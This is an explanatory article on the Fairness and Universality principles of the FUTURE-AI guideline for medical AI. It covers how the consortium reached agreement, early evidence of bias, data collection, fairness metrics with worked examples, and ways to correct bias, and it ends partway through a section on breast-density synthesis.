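# Fairness and universality in medical AI: the FUTURE-AI principles of Karim Lekadir and coauthors

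## What the two principles say and how they were agreed

Hospitals and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate a patient's risk of disease and predict how a treatment will turn out. Developers train these tools on the records of past patients, so a tool's accuracy depends on how closely new patients, and the clinics and scanners that serve them, resemble those in the records. When they differ a lot, the tool may fail some groups of patients more often than others, or be less accurate at another hospital.

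*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) describes software that outlines the heart on medical images. It was trained on data from nearly equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the subjects were White. The software worked consistently for both sexes, but its average accuracy was 93% for White subjects and 83% for Chinese subjects. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology* (Kuno, Osumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of accuracy at a new hospital. Woollie, a language model trained on patient data from a New York cancer centre, predicted whether a cancer would progress with a score of 0.97 there and 0.88 at a hospital in San Francisco, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork.

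Karim Lekadir, of the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Lab at the University of Barcelona, led the work on FUTURE-AI, a guideline for people who build, test and run AI tools in healthcare. Lekadir is first and corresponding author of the paper presenting the guideline, published in the medical journal BMJ in February 2025. Lekadir wrote the first draft with the last author, Martijn Starmans of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. According to CORDIS, the EU's information service on the research it funds, the guideline came out of a project on cancer-imaging data, whose team invited other projects to take part.

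In *FUTURE-AI*, published in the BMJ, Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) set out 30 recommendations on behalf of a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries. They group 23 of them under six principles: Fairness, Universality, Traceability, Usability, Robustness and Explainability. The other seven are general and cover matters such as privacy and regulation. Fairness and Universality together account for seven of the 23.

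### The definitions and the ratings

Under the Fairness principle, an AI tool should "maintain the same performance" across patients and groups of patients, including disadvantaged and under-represented groups. Lekadir and colleagues define bias as a departure from this standard. They trace it to differences in the attributes of patients, such as sex, age, ethnicity, income or other illnesses, and of the data (the hospital, the machine, the person who labelled the images). They accept that perfect fairness might be impossible in practice, so developers should identify, report and minimise bias until performance is ideally the same, and at least highly similar, across subgroups.

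Universality means that a tool keeps working outside the controlled environment where its developers built it. It should work for new patients, for new users such as other clinicians and, "when applicable", for new clinical sites. Because of that qualifier, developers' obligations depend on how widely the tool is meant to be used, and they need not show that a tool intended for a single hospital works at a second one.

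The principles overlap, since the hospital and the scanner count as possible sources of bias under Fairness, but they are not the same. Suppose a tool misses one cancer in ten at the hospital where it was developed and three in ten at the next, for women and men alike. It is fair with respect to sex but does not generalise. A tool that misses more skin cancers on dark skin than on light skin, by the same margin in every clinic, generalises across clinics but is unfair with respect to skin colour.

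The consortium rated every recommendation twice, once for research tools (at the proof-of-concept stage) and once for deployable tools (intended for patient care).

| Recommendation | Research tools | Deployable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness 1: define sources of bias | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Fairness 2: collect attributes of patients and data | Recommended | Recommended |
| Fairness 3: evaluate bias and, when needed, corrections | Recommended | Highly recommended |
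| Universality 1: define clinical settings and how they vary | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Universality 2: use community standards | Recommended | Recommended |
| Universality 3: evaluate on external data or at several sites | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Universality 4: evaluate performance at the local site | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A team can therefore publish a research prototype without testing it for bias and still meet the only highly recommended item under Fairness. Universality is stricter at that stage, because testing on outside data is already highly recommended.

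The rating for collecting attributes is harder to understand. It stays at "recommended" even for deployable tools, although a developer who has not recorded patients' ethnicity cannot compare results by ethnicity. Privacy is a plausible reason, since Lekadir and colleagues warn that such data make it easier to re-identify a patient. Still, a highly recommended test depends on data whose collection is only recommended. Only four of the 30 recommendations keep the lower rating for deployable tools, and two of them are in this table.

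### How the consortium reached agreement

The consortium used a modified Delphi method, in which experts comment and vote on a list of statements over several rounds and the organisers revise the list between rounds. The process took eight rounds over 24 months.

The work began with 18 people from five European projects on AI in medical imaging, who formed groups of three, one for each principle. Each group reviewed the literature, defined its principle and proposed six to ten practices. After removing duplicates, they had 55 draft recommendations. They had listed the advice to train a tool on representative data under both Fairness and Robustness but kept it only under Robustness, so a developer who works through the Fairness list alone will not find it.

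An enlarged group of 72 experts then rated the drafts in an online survey, on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". The organisers kept the items with more than 90% agreement, merged some others and dropped those that drew considerable criticism, most of which prescribed a specific method. That left 22 recommendations and 16 points of contention. The experts disagreed, for example, on whether clinical evaluation should take place at several centres or locally; the final list includes both, as Universality 3 and 4. In the following rounds the experts widened the scope from medical imaging to healthcare in general, brought the total to 30 recommendations and added the ratings.

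The group originally focused on Europe, according to the Champalimaud Foundation, a Lisbon institute with a researcher in the consortium. For the sixth round, the organisers invited 44 experts who had not yet taken part, including patient advocates and regulatory specialists, with particular attention to Africa, Latin America and Asia. When these newcomers did not clearly agree on a recommendation, it was usually because the wording was unclear. Participants dealt with the remaining issues in four online meetings in June 2023. They judged it impractical at scale to have third parties carry out the clinical evaluations, especially where resources are short, so the guideline allows developers to evaluate their own tools.

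In the final vote, fewer than 5% of members disagreed with any recommendation, and most of the remaining disagreement was about the choice between "recommended" and "highly recommended".

That figure shows that specialists from many countries and disciplines can accept each of the 30 statements after a long argument about their wording. This matters because a guideline that clinicians or ethicists rejected would have little chance of adoption. But agreement was easier to reach than the figure suggests, because the organisers had already discarded most proposals that named a method, and few experts would vote against a statement as general as "evaluate potential biases". The voters were also members of the consortium, and they included only some of the 44 outsiders. Finally, disagreement below 5% is a weaker result than agreement above 95% if voters could also answer "neutral" or "no opinion",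 as they could in the sixth round.

The process also did not compare tools built under the guideline with tools built without it. Clinical studies would have to show whether patients receive earlier diagnoses or suffer fewer errors when a developer follows the seven recommendations, since experts can agree on a practice that later turns out to make no difference. The experts also voted on each item separately, which does not measure the burden of following all 30 recommendations at once. Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that the costs might be substantial and could widen disparities in AI adoption, particularly for small developers and poorly funded health systems.

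### Two changes of meaning

Universality had a different meaning in the 2021 imaging paper, where Lekadir and colleagues subtitled the principle "For Standardised AI in Medical Imaging" and recommended that developers adopt common standards at every stage. They worried that tools built on private conventions cannot work together or be compared. Research groups studying COVID-19 on chest scans, for instance, had sorted patients into two, four or six categories, or scored the severity of lung damage on scales up to 24 or 35. All seven checklist items under Universality concerned shared practice: the clinical definition of the task, software, image annotation, the calculation of measurements from images, evaluation metrics, reference datasets and reporting. None of them called for testing the tool at a new hospital. The paper listed collecting data from several centres under Fairness instead.

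By 2025 the goal of universality had become that a tool should work outside the setting where it was developed. Using standards was now only one of four recommendations, and it had the lower rating for both classes of tool. The guideline's wider scope may have contributed to the change, since conventions for medical images are of little help to someone who works on genomic data or a phone app. The new meaning is more demanding. A developer can show compliance with a standard by documenting the choice of file format or disease definition, but showing that a tool generalises requires results from new patients, and a tool can conform to every standard and still perform badly on them.

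The definition of Fairness changed less obviously. The 2021 version required the same performance for similarly situated individuals ("individual fairness") and for groups ("group fairness"). *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the BMJ paper, still required the same performance in its July 2024 version. The BMJ paper was the first version to state that perfect fairness might be impossible and to accept "highly similar" performance.

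This change weakens the target, especially because the guideline sets no general limit on how much performance may differ. The duty on developers, however, became stricter. In the preprint, they were to minimise biases "or" to identify and report them, so disclosure alone could suffice. In the BMJ, Lekadir and colleagues expect developers to identify, report and minimise biases. The BMJ definition still opens with "the same performance" and only then qualifies it, so a reader who quotes the first sentence alone will overstate what the consortium agreed to.

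### Who has used the guideline

So far researchers have used FUTURE-AI mainly to assess other people's finished work. In the most thorough example, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025), Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues scored 325 studies on all 30 recommendations, giving half points for partial compliance. The mean score was 5.1 out of 30 and the highest was 11.5. The studies averaged 1.1 out of 3 on Fairness and 0.8 out of 4 on Universality. Most (83%) had at least partly reported patients' attributes, but only 70 had tested their tool on external data. The studies date from 2008 to July 2024, before the BMJ paper, so we cannot use the scores to judge whether the guideline changes anyone's behaviour. The reviewers also interpreted the guideline differently at first. On a subset that all three scored, their agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.92 (1 being perfect)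 after they discussed their differences.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched the public summaries of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2021 and 2025. They found evidence on Fairness in 25.0% of 519 summaries and on Universality in 33.5%. The share for Fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The overall figures exclude 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence; with those included, the shares drop to about 12% and 16%. However, Salih and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may have run a test and left it out of the summary.

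Both audits have close ties to the guideline, since Starmans is last author of the tumour review and Lekadir of the study of US devices. A third audit, *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), is by Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, who are not among the BMJ paper's authors and mostly work at the imaging company Quibim. It reviewed 67 studies of foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. It counted a principle as reported if a study described even one matching step, and still found the coverage uneven. Its figures on testing show the gap that Universality is meant to close. Of the 67 studies, 56 used data from several centres, but only 23 explicitly tested whether performance carried over from one centre to another.

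Fewer projects have used the guideline to build something, and the one clear example is not encouraging. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (2025) maps the features of the AI Product Passport, a system for documenting medical AI, to the six principles. Under Universality it lists an export function that lets users choose how much detail to see. This may be convenient, but it has no bearing on whether a tool works at another hospital, which is what the principle is about.

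Other works recommend or discuss the guideline without applying it. Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024), in practice recommendations for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics published in *ESR Essentials*, propose it as a supplement to health technology assessment, which public agencies use to judge whether a new treatment or device is worth paying for. Starmans is again a coauthor. Kuno and colleagues present the six principles as requirements for AI in cancer care, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, summarises them. None of these works follows a tool from planning to daily use under the guideline and measures what happened to patients. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 guide to dental imaging, acknowledges that evidence from prospective clinical deployment in its specialty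 is still limited and that FUTURE-AI serves there mainly to help researchers anticipate what they will need later.

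## Planning and collecting data

Before they train a tool, developers decide whom it is for, what it should predict and which records to collect. These choices help determine whether the tool will be fair and transferable. In the BMJ guideline, Lekadir and colleagues ask developers to start by listing possible sources of bias (Fairness 1) and the clinical settings where people will use the tool (Universality 1). These lists then guide data collection. A team that forgets to list breast density, for example, will probably not record it, and then cannot check whether its tool misses more cancers in women with dense breasts.

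### Listing the sources of bias

Lekadir and colleagues want patients, clinicians, epidemiologists, ethicists and social carers to help draw up the list of biases. The list should cover standard attributes such as sex, age and socioeconomic status, as well as those specific to the application. Their examples are skin colour for skin cancer detection and breast density for mammography, since dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. They advise developers not to assume they already know the sources of bias, because these differ between applications.

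The list should also include human bias, especially in labelling. In 2021, Lekadir and colleagues cited a study of breast screening in which radiologists were less likely to detect cancers in women from ethnic minorities or with low incomes. If a developer uses such readings as training labels, the tool learns to treat the missed tumours as healthy tissue. The radiologists may have missed these cancers because the women were younger and had denser breasts, or because the women lacked private insurance and received poorer care. More images of dense breasts would help in the first case, while in the second the developer would need better labels, for instance from biopsies and later diagnoses.

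Consultation takes time, but some evidence suggests it identifies groups that developers would otherwise miss. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic attributes such as sex and race, and only 14% by clinical attributes. None looked at disability or at patients with limited English.

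The researchers then asked patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care and identified 11 groups that might be at risk, most of them defined by clinical or socioeconomic factors. One clinician said that dialysis makes blood results fluctuate, which could cause errors in a tool that predicts whether the next blood test is worth doing. A developer of a tool for detecting a rare heart muscle disease mentioned young Black athletes, whose healthy heart tracings can resemble those of people with the disease. Patients worried that people with limited English would not understand their discharge instructions, a problem that a tool for preventing readmissions might miss. These are mostly concerns rather than measured failures, because Mahamadou and colleagues did not test the tools on the 11 groups. Gichoya also belongs to the FUTURE-AI consortium.

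### The early evidence of bias

Lekadir and colleagues based their 2021 case for the Fairness principle on studies that are now several years old. Three of them became standard examples, and two of the figures need correction or explanation.

The best known example concerns an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Their article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile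 of risk for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Lekadir and colleagues reported these numbers correctly in 2021, but their wording, "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", follows the original abstract and is easy to misread as the proportion of all Black patients who received help.

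The 2021 paper blamed algorithmic bias mainly on training data that lack diversity and balance, but the bias here had a different cause. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs instead of illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With more records of Black patients, the algorithm would have learned the same lower costs. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so a simple count would have suggested that the algorithm favoured them. Under the BMJ guideline, developers should look for bias in labelling and in the choice of inputs, but the guideline does not mention the choice of what to predict. A team could read "labelling" as image annotation and overlook the decision that mattered most in this case.

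The 2021 paper cited *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study of tools that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. According to Lekadir and colleagues, under-diagnosis was most frequent in female patients under 20, Black patients and patients with basic health insurance. The tools had been trained on large datasets, so having more data was not enough to remove these differences.

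In the third study, *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined the geographic origin of US patient data used to train diagnostic algorithms in papers from 2015 to 2019. They could identify where at least one group of patients came from in 56 of 74 studies. California appeared in 22 of the 56, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. The 2021 FUTURE-AI paper stated that 24 of the 50 states had contributed no data, but the correct number is 34, and Kaushal and colleagues list those states by name.

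Lekadir and colleagues also wrote that 71% of the studies used data "from just three states". More precisely, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 71% used some data from those states, and about 60% used data only from them. Some patients from the 34 missing states may still have been included, because certain studies drew on national trials or image collections that could not be assigned to a single state.

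Newer work suggests that a similar problem exists between countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 164 studies that reported where their patients lived. In these studies, 95.1% of the patient groups came from high-income and upper-middle-income countries, and none came from low-income countries. However, these were patients in studies of mature tools, and the tools were not necessarily trained on their records.

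### Defining the settings

Under Universality 1, developers state whether people will use the tool in primary care, hospitals or patients' homes, in one country or several, and with ample or limited resources. They then write down what each setting needs and how the settings differ. Lekadir and colleagues mention staff experience and digital skills, medical equipment, IT systems, data formats and measurement procedures.

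For example, a tool that reads magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans may be intended for a market where hospitals have scanners with magnets stronger than 1.5 tesla and smaller clinics have 0.5-tesla machines, which generally produce noisier images. The developer can comply with the recommendation either by including the clinics and collecting scans from their machines, or by excluding them and saying so. This flexibility is reasonable for a specialised tool, but it also lets developers avoid the harder data collection by defining the market narrowly, which leaves the clinics with weaker scanners without the tool.

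Staff differ too, including in skill. A mammography study cited in the 2021 paper found that computer support improved the decisions of less skilled radiologists but worsened those of highly skilled ones. Lekadir and colleagues suspected that the highly skilled radiologists trusted the computer too much. A developer who treats radiologists as a single kind of user would not anticipate this.

### Choosing shared standards

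Once the settings are known, the team has to make data from them compatible. Universality 2 recommends standards that the medical and technical communities already share. The four best-known ones in the guideline do different jobs:

| Standard | What it standardises | Example: a patient with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT | Clinical terms, each with a code | The same code for the disease, whatever words the doctor typed |
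| OMOP | The structure of a database of patient records | The table and columns that hold the diagnosis and its date |
| DICOM | The format and transfer of medical images | The heart scan, together with details of the scanner |
| FHIR | The exchange of health records between computer systems | The request through which a tool obtains the patient's blood results |

Lekadir and colleagues also recommend standard definitions of diseases, such as a medical society's definition of heart failure, and standard labels, such as the BI-RADS categories that radiologists use for breast imaging.

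The COVID-19 scans mentioned earlier show why definitions matter as much as file formats. One group labelled scans "typical", "indeterminate", "atypical" or "negative", while another recorded only whether disease was present or absent. Merging the two sets of labels requires deciding what to do with the indeterminate cases. A third scheme had six categories, the last being a positive PCR test, a laboratory result that a radiologist cannot see on a scan. The severity scores were just as hard to combine. The 24-point scale rated six zones of the lungs from 0 to 4, and the 35-point scale rated five lobes from 0 to 7. Because the scales divide the lungs differently, a developer cannot convert one total into the other.

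Lekadir and colleagues noted in 2021 that software packages gave different values for the same image feature, even when they used the same equation, because their settings and image processing differed. An international group of 25 teams, the Imaging Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, agreed on common conventions in response to such differences.

The 2021 paper nevertheless warned that too many standards, or inflexible ones, could hinder innovation, and proposed a minimal set. This limit is sensible because researchers need time to try different classifications of a new disease, and a standard fixed in the first months of the pandemic might have preserved a poor one. Standards also don't correct bias in the content of the records. The referral algorithm used insurance claims, which already follow common codes and formats, but the claims still contained the spending gap.

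### Collecting representative data

The experts kept the guideline's advice on whose records to collect only under Robustness, which concerns a tool's accuracy when its input data vary. The advice fits there because the data should cover variations in equipment, image quality and procedures as well as in patients. But Lekadir and colleagues acknowledge that representative data also help developers estimate and reduce bias, so any plan for Fairness should include this advice too.

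The draft had called for "diverse, heterogeneous data". In the fourth round of consultation, many experts objected that "heterogeneous" was ambiguous and that "representative" better captured the essential characteristics of a population. For example, scans from ten university hospitals with ten brands of scanner are heterogeneous, but they may include hardly any patients from rural clinics. To call data representative, a developer first has to say whom they represent, based on the list of intended settings.

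Representative data contain few people from small groups. Suppose that 2% of a tool's future patients belong to a certain ethnic minority. A representative set of 1,000 records includes about 20 of them. If five of the 20 have the disease, each missed case lowers the share of cases detected by 20 percentage points, which is too coarse to tell whether the tool works for them. In 2021, Lekadir and colleagues advised developers to balance their data across sex, age, ethnic and socioeconomic groups as far as possible, which means collecting more from small groups than their share of the population. The BMJ guideline recommends that developers "enrich" their data according to the variations they have identified, and allows synthetic images, but no longer recommends balancing the data. Developers would do well to collect both a representative set, to estimate how the tool will perform overall,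 and extra records from small groups, to see how it performs for them.

Developers need to compare their data with the population that a hospital serves, not only with its past patients, because copying the hospital's whole archive is not enough to obtain representative data. The 2021 paper cited a US study in which racial minorities and people of low socioeconomic status missed more imaging appointments than others, and a missed appointment leaves no scan in the archive.

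### Recording attributes and protecting privacy

Comparing groups requires data on people's attributes, such as gender and ethnicity, which developers should collect under Fairness 2. Many research teams do not report even these basic attributes. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* found that about 84% of the clinical AI studies it reviewed worldwide had no breakdown by ethnicity and 31% had none by gender. Among US studies, the figures were 44% and 23%.

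Some of the gaps are deliberate, because hospitals often strip personal attributes from images before sharing them. A combination of age, sex, ethnicity and a rare illness may be enough to identify someone in a small town. Lekadir and colleagues rely on patients' informed consent and ethics committees to weigh this risk against the benefit of detecting discrimination. They also list technical protections, including federated learning, in which a model trains at each hospital without the records leaving it, and k-anonymity, which ensures that every combination of attributes applies to at least *k* people. However, k-anonymity often works by merging or deleting the rarest combinations, and these may be the subgroups needed to test for bias.

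Leaving out ethnicity also does not guarantee that a tool ignores it. The 2021 paper cited early research in which AI identified patients' race from X-rays and mammograms, which human experts could not do. A tool might therefore treat groups differently while its developer lacks the data to detect it. It is better to collect such attributes and restrict access to them for privacy than never to collect them.

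EU law also allows developers to use sensitive data to address bias, within narrow limits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers may use sensitive data for this purpose only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass them to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

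The last condition fits poorly with the FUTURE-AI guideline, which recommends periodic audits for new biases after a tool enters use. A developer would need either to delete the ethnicity data and collect them again for the next audit, or to find another legal basis for keeping them.

### Dealing with incomplete records

Even a team with permission to collect attributes such as ethnicity will find that some data are missing. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* describes hospital records that covered ethnicity only by noting whether patients identified as Hispanic, and 37% of the answers were missing. Of the patients who answered, 8.6% were Hispanic, compared with 12% of the population of Massachusetts, where most of them lived. The researchers suspected a bias in who seeks treatment. Hispanic patients may also have skipped the question more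 often than others.

When collecting complete data is too difficult, Lekadir and colleagues suggest in the BMJ that developers either estimate the missing attributes from other information or remove the incomplete records. They let developers choose case by case and do not warn that removing records can create bias.

In an earlier paper, published in 2021, Lekadir and colleagues cited a cancer study that left out some patients because their records lacked details such as tumour stage or size. The excluded patients tended to live further from the hospital, and a higher percentage of them had died. Leaving them out made the remaining group look healthier and more local than the hospital's patients as a whole.

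In a made-up example, 800 of 1,000 patients have complete records and 10% of them die, while the other 200 have incomplete records and 25% of them die. The true death rate is 13%, but a developer who drops the incomplete records trains a tool on a group with a rate of 10%. The tool will tend to underestimate risk, especially for patients like those who were dropped. Testing it on other complete records will not reveal the error, because the same kinds of patients are missing there too.

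The cancer study concerned missing clinical details, whereas the BMJ advice covers attributes, which also include sex and ethnicity. A missing ethnicity entry may be unrelated to how ill a patient is, but developers can only find out by comparing patients with and without missing entries. The 2021 paper told developers to analyse and report the biases that exclusions cause, and the BMJ text would be safer if it had kept that instruction.

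Estimating missing values keeps every patient in the dataset but can hide differences between groups. If a method assigns most blanks to the majority, some minority patients are counted in the majority's results, and a gap between the groups may look smaller than it is. Often the developer doesn't need to exclude patients or estimate their missing values across the whole dataset. In the dementia records, a team could train on every patient, mark the 37% as "unknown", and leave them out only when comparing Hispanic patients with others. It could then report the tool's results for the "unknown" patients separately.

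## Testing whether a tool treats groups of patients alike

Once a team has a working tool and knows the patients' attributes, it can check whether the tool performs equally well for different groups. Under Fairness 3, Lekadir and colleagues want developers to choose the attributes to compare, pick a metric and the range of values that counts as fair, and then test the tool against that range. If developers find a bias, they should try to correct it, check how the correction affects accuracy, and report any bias that remains.

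For deployable tools, the consortium recommends this test more strongly than collecting the patient attributes it requires. Under Fairness 3, developers should run the test "when possible", meaning when they have those attributes. A company that never recorded ethnicity can therefore skip the test for ethnic bias without departing from any highly recommended item. It would be better to give both recommendations the same rating for deployable tools, or at least to have developers name the groups they could not test.

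### Choosing groups and metrics

The groups should come from the list of possible biases drawn up during planning. Testing one attribute at a time can miss a problem. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that flags men and women equally often but White patients more often than Black patients. A bias may also affect only a combination of attributes, such as older Black women.

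Lekadir and colleagues suggest true positive rates, statistical parity, group fairness and equalised odds as metrics. Group fairness is a family of criteria that includes the other three. Developers can calculate these metrics from four counts: ill patients the tool flags (true positives, TP), ill patients it misses (false negatives, FN), healthy patients it flags (false positives, FP) and healthy patients it does not flag (true negatives, TN).

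- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- Statistical parity difference = share of group B flagged − share of group A flagged
- Equalised odds: TPR is the same in A and B, and so is FPR

A looser criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates across groups. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) write in *What is Fair?* that it suits tools for which missing an illness is the worst error. They prefer equalised odds when false alarms also do harm, as in COVID-19 screening, where one group might undergo more unnecessary tests than another.

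The FUTURE-AI definition of Fairness covers individuals as well as groups, but nearly all the available metrics compare groups. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 metrics, 60 of which compare groups. All 35 studies in the 2026 review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* used group metrics.

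### A worked example

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 20% of each group are ill. It wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged (TPR) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Healthy patients flagged (FPR) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All patients flagged | 220 (22%) | 180 (18%) |
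| Ill patients missed | 20 | 60 |

The statistical parity difference is 0.18 − 0.22 = −0.04. In the BMJ guideline, Lekadir and colleagues give −0.1 to 0.1 as an example of a fair range, so this tool passes, although it misses three times as many ill patients in group B. It fails equalised odds because the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points.

The reason is that the share of patients flagged includes both ill and healthy people. If *p* is the proportion who are ill, the share flagged is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When *p* and FPR are the same in both groups, the parity difference is *p* times the gap in TPR. With 20% ill, that gap can reach 50 points before the parity difference exceeds the 10-point limit. If fewer than 10% are ill, a tool could find every case in one group and none in the other and still pass.

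A tool that makes no errors can also fail on this metric. If 30% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 10% of the 1,000 in group B are ill, the tool flags 300 and 100 patients. The parity difference is −0.20, well outside the range. Gao and colleagues note that researchers seldom use statistical parity in health because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Multiple sclerosis, for example, affects more women than men.

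Statistical parity is more useful when developers cannot trust the records of who is ill, because it does not use them. Matos and colleagues argue that a metric of this kind might have exposed the flaw in the referral algorithm that used low spending as a sign of good health. Plain parity would probably not have revealed it, since the algorithm selected Black patients slightly more often than White ones. The developers would have needed conditional statistical parity, which in this case means comparing Black and White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. It is one of the few metrics that Matos and colleagues recommend, under certain conditions.

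Their review also describes a real tool that predicts which glaucoma patients will need surgery within 12 months. Its developers used the records of nearly 40,000 people. When the model had no access to sensitive attributes, the parity difference between the sexes was 0.134, which is outside the guideline's example range. When it had access, the difference was 0.038, which is within the range. Hiding a patient's sex from a model therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Whether the smaller difference is fairer depends on whether men and women need the surgery equally often.

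### When groups are small

In the worked example, each group has 200 ill patients, enough to show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, is 85% to 93% for group A and 63% to 76% for group B.

Many subgroups are small, so estimates of a tool's accuracy in them are imprecise. If a tool finds 30 of 40 cases, its true positive rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 86%. The tool could be missing anywhere from one in seven to four in ten ill patients. If it finds 300 of 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 71% to 79%.

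A developer who compares small subgroups and finds no statistically significant difference has not shown that the tool is fair. Matos and colleagues point out that most fairness metrics come without confidence intervals, and that researchers have not yet agreed on how many patients a fairness test needs. At a minimum, developers should publish the number of ill patients in each subgroup next to the rates.

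### Ways to correct a bias

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can change the data, for instance by repeating records from a small group, giving them more weight or adding synthetic images. But synthetic data can also introduce bias. Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that image generators may produce too few images of darker skin.

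Training adjusts a model to reduce an error score. Developers can add a penalty to this score when the model does worse for one group. They can also train a second model to predict each patient's group from the first model's internal data, and penalise the first model whenever the prediction is correct. This second method is meant to produce a "bias free" representation, which no longer reveals the group.

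Developers can change a tool's outputs after training. If the tool produces a risk score, they can flag patients in the poorly served group at a lower score, which finds more ill patients but flags more healthy ones. Lekadir and colleagues mention equalised odds postprocessing, which changes some outputs at random, with probabilities chosen to make error rates equal across groups. Both approaches require data on each patient's group.

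Changing a tool's results at random to equalize groups can harm patients. Suppose the tool in the worked example gives only a yes or no, and the developer wants to raise group B's true positive rate to 90%. The tool leaves 820 people in group B unflagged, and its output doesn't distinguish the 60 who are ill from the rest. Flagging two-thirds of the 820 at random would find 40 more ill patients and wrongly flag about 507 healthy people. The developer could instead cancel two in nine of group A's flags at random. This would lower group A's true positive rate to 70%, the same as group B's, by leaving 40 more ill people unflagged.

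### Heart scans

The heart software that Lekadir and colleagues cited in 2021 is an early example of both a bias and its correction. In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis*, Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2021) used scans of 5,903 people from the UK Biobank, a large research database. They trained the software on scans of 4,723 people and tested it on scans of 590.

The 93% and 83% that Lekadir and colleagues called accuracy are Dice scores, which measure how well the software's outline overlaps with an expert's. The score was 93.5% for White subjects, 85.9% for Black and 83.8% for Chinese. A second table in the study lists 87.6% for Chinese subjects, so the widely cited ten-point gap may be overstated. The smallest ethnic group had 87 people in the whole dataset, so the test set probably included about nine of them.

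The researchers then tried three corrections and, for comparison, trained the software on a small, perfectly balanced dataset. The error ratio below is the error for the worst-served group divided by the error for the best-served group, so a ratio of 1 means all groups have the same error.

| Training method | Average score across six groups | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7% | 2.38 |
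| Equal numbers from each group in every training batch | 93.2% | 1.62 |
| Joint training with a model that identifies ethnicity | 89.6% | 1.65 |
| Separate model for each group | 92.6% | 1.35 |
| Small balanced dataset | 80.3% | 1.09 |

The balanced dataset contained 87 people from each group, 522 in all. It gave the most equal results but also the worst, because every group's score fell to about 80%. A developer who looked only at the error ratio would still choose this version.

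Balanced batches gave a much better trade-off. They raised the scores of all the minority groups to between 93% and 94%, while the published averages imply that the score for White subjects fell from 93.5% to about 91%. Separate models gave slightly more equal scores, but a hospital would have to enter each patient's ethnicity to use them.

### Dense breasts

The guideline's example of a bias specific to one application is breast density, which Lekadir's own group has studied. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that found 95% of masses in fatty breasts and 82% in extremely dense ones. Both types were rare in the training data, at 9% and 5%, so rarity alone does not explain the gap.

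The researchers trained image generators to turn mammograms of fatty breasts into realistic images of dense ones. They used only healthy mammograms so that the generators would not learn to add tumours. They then added the synthetic images to the detection tool's training data and tested the tool on 120 mammograms of extremely dense breasts. They scored the tool by roughly the share of masses it found, averaged over settings that allow up to one false alarm per image.

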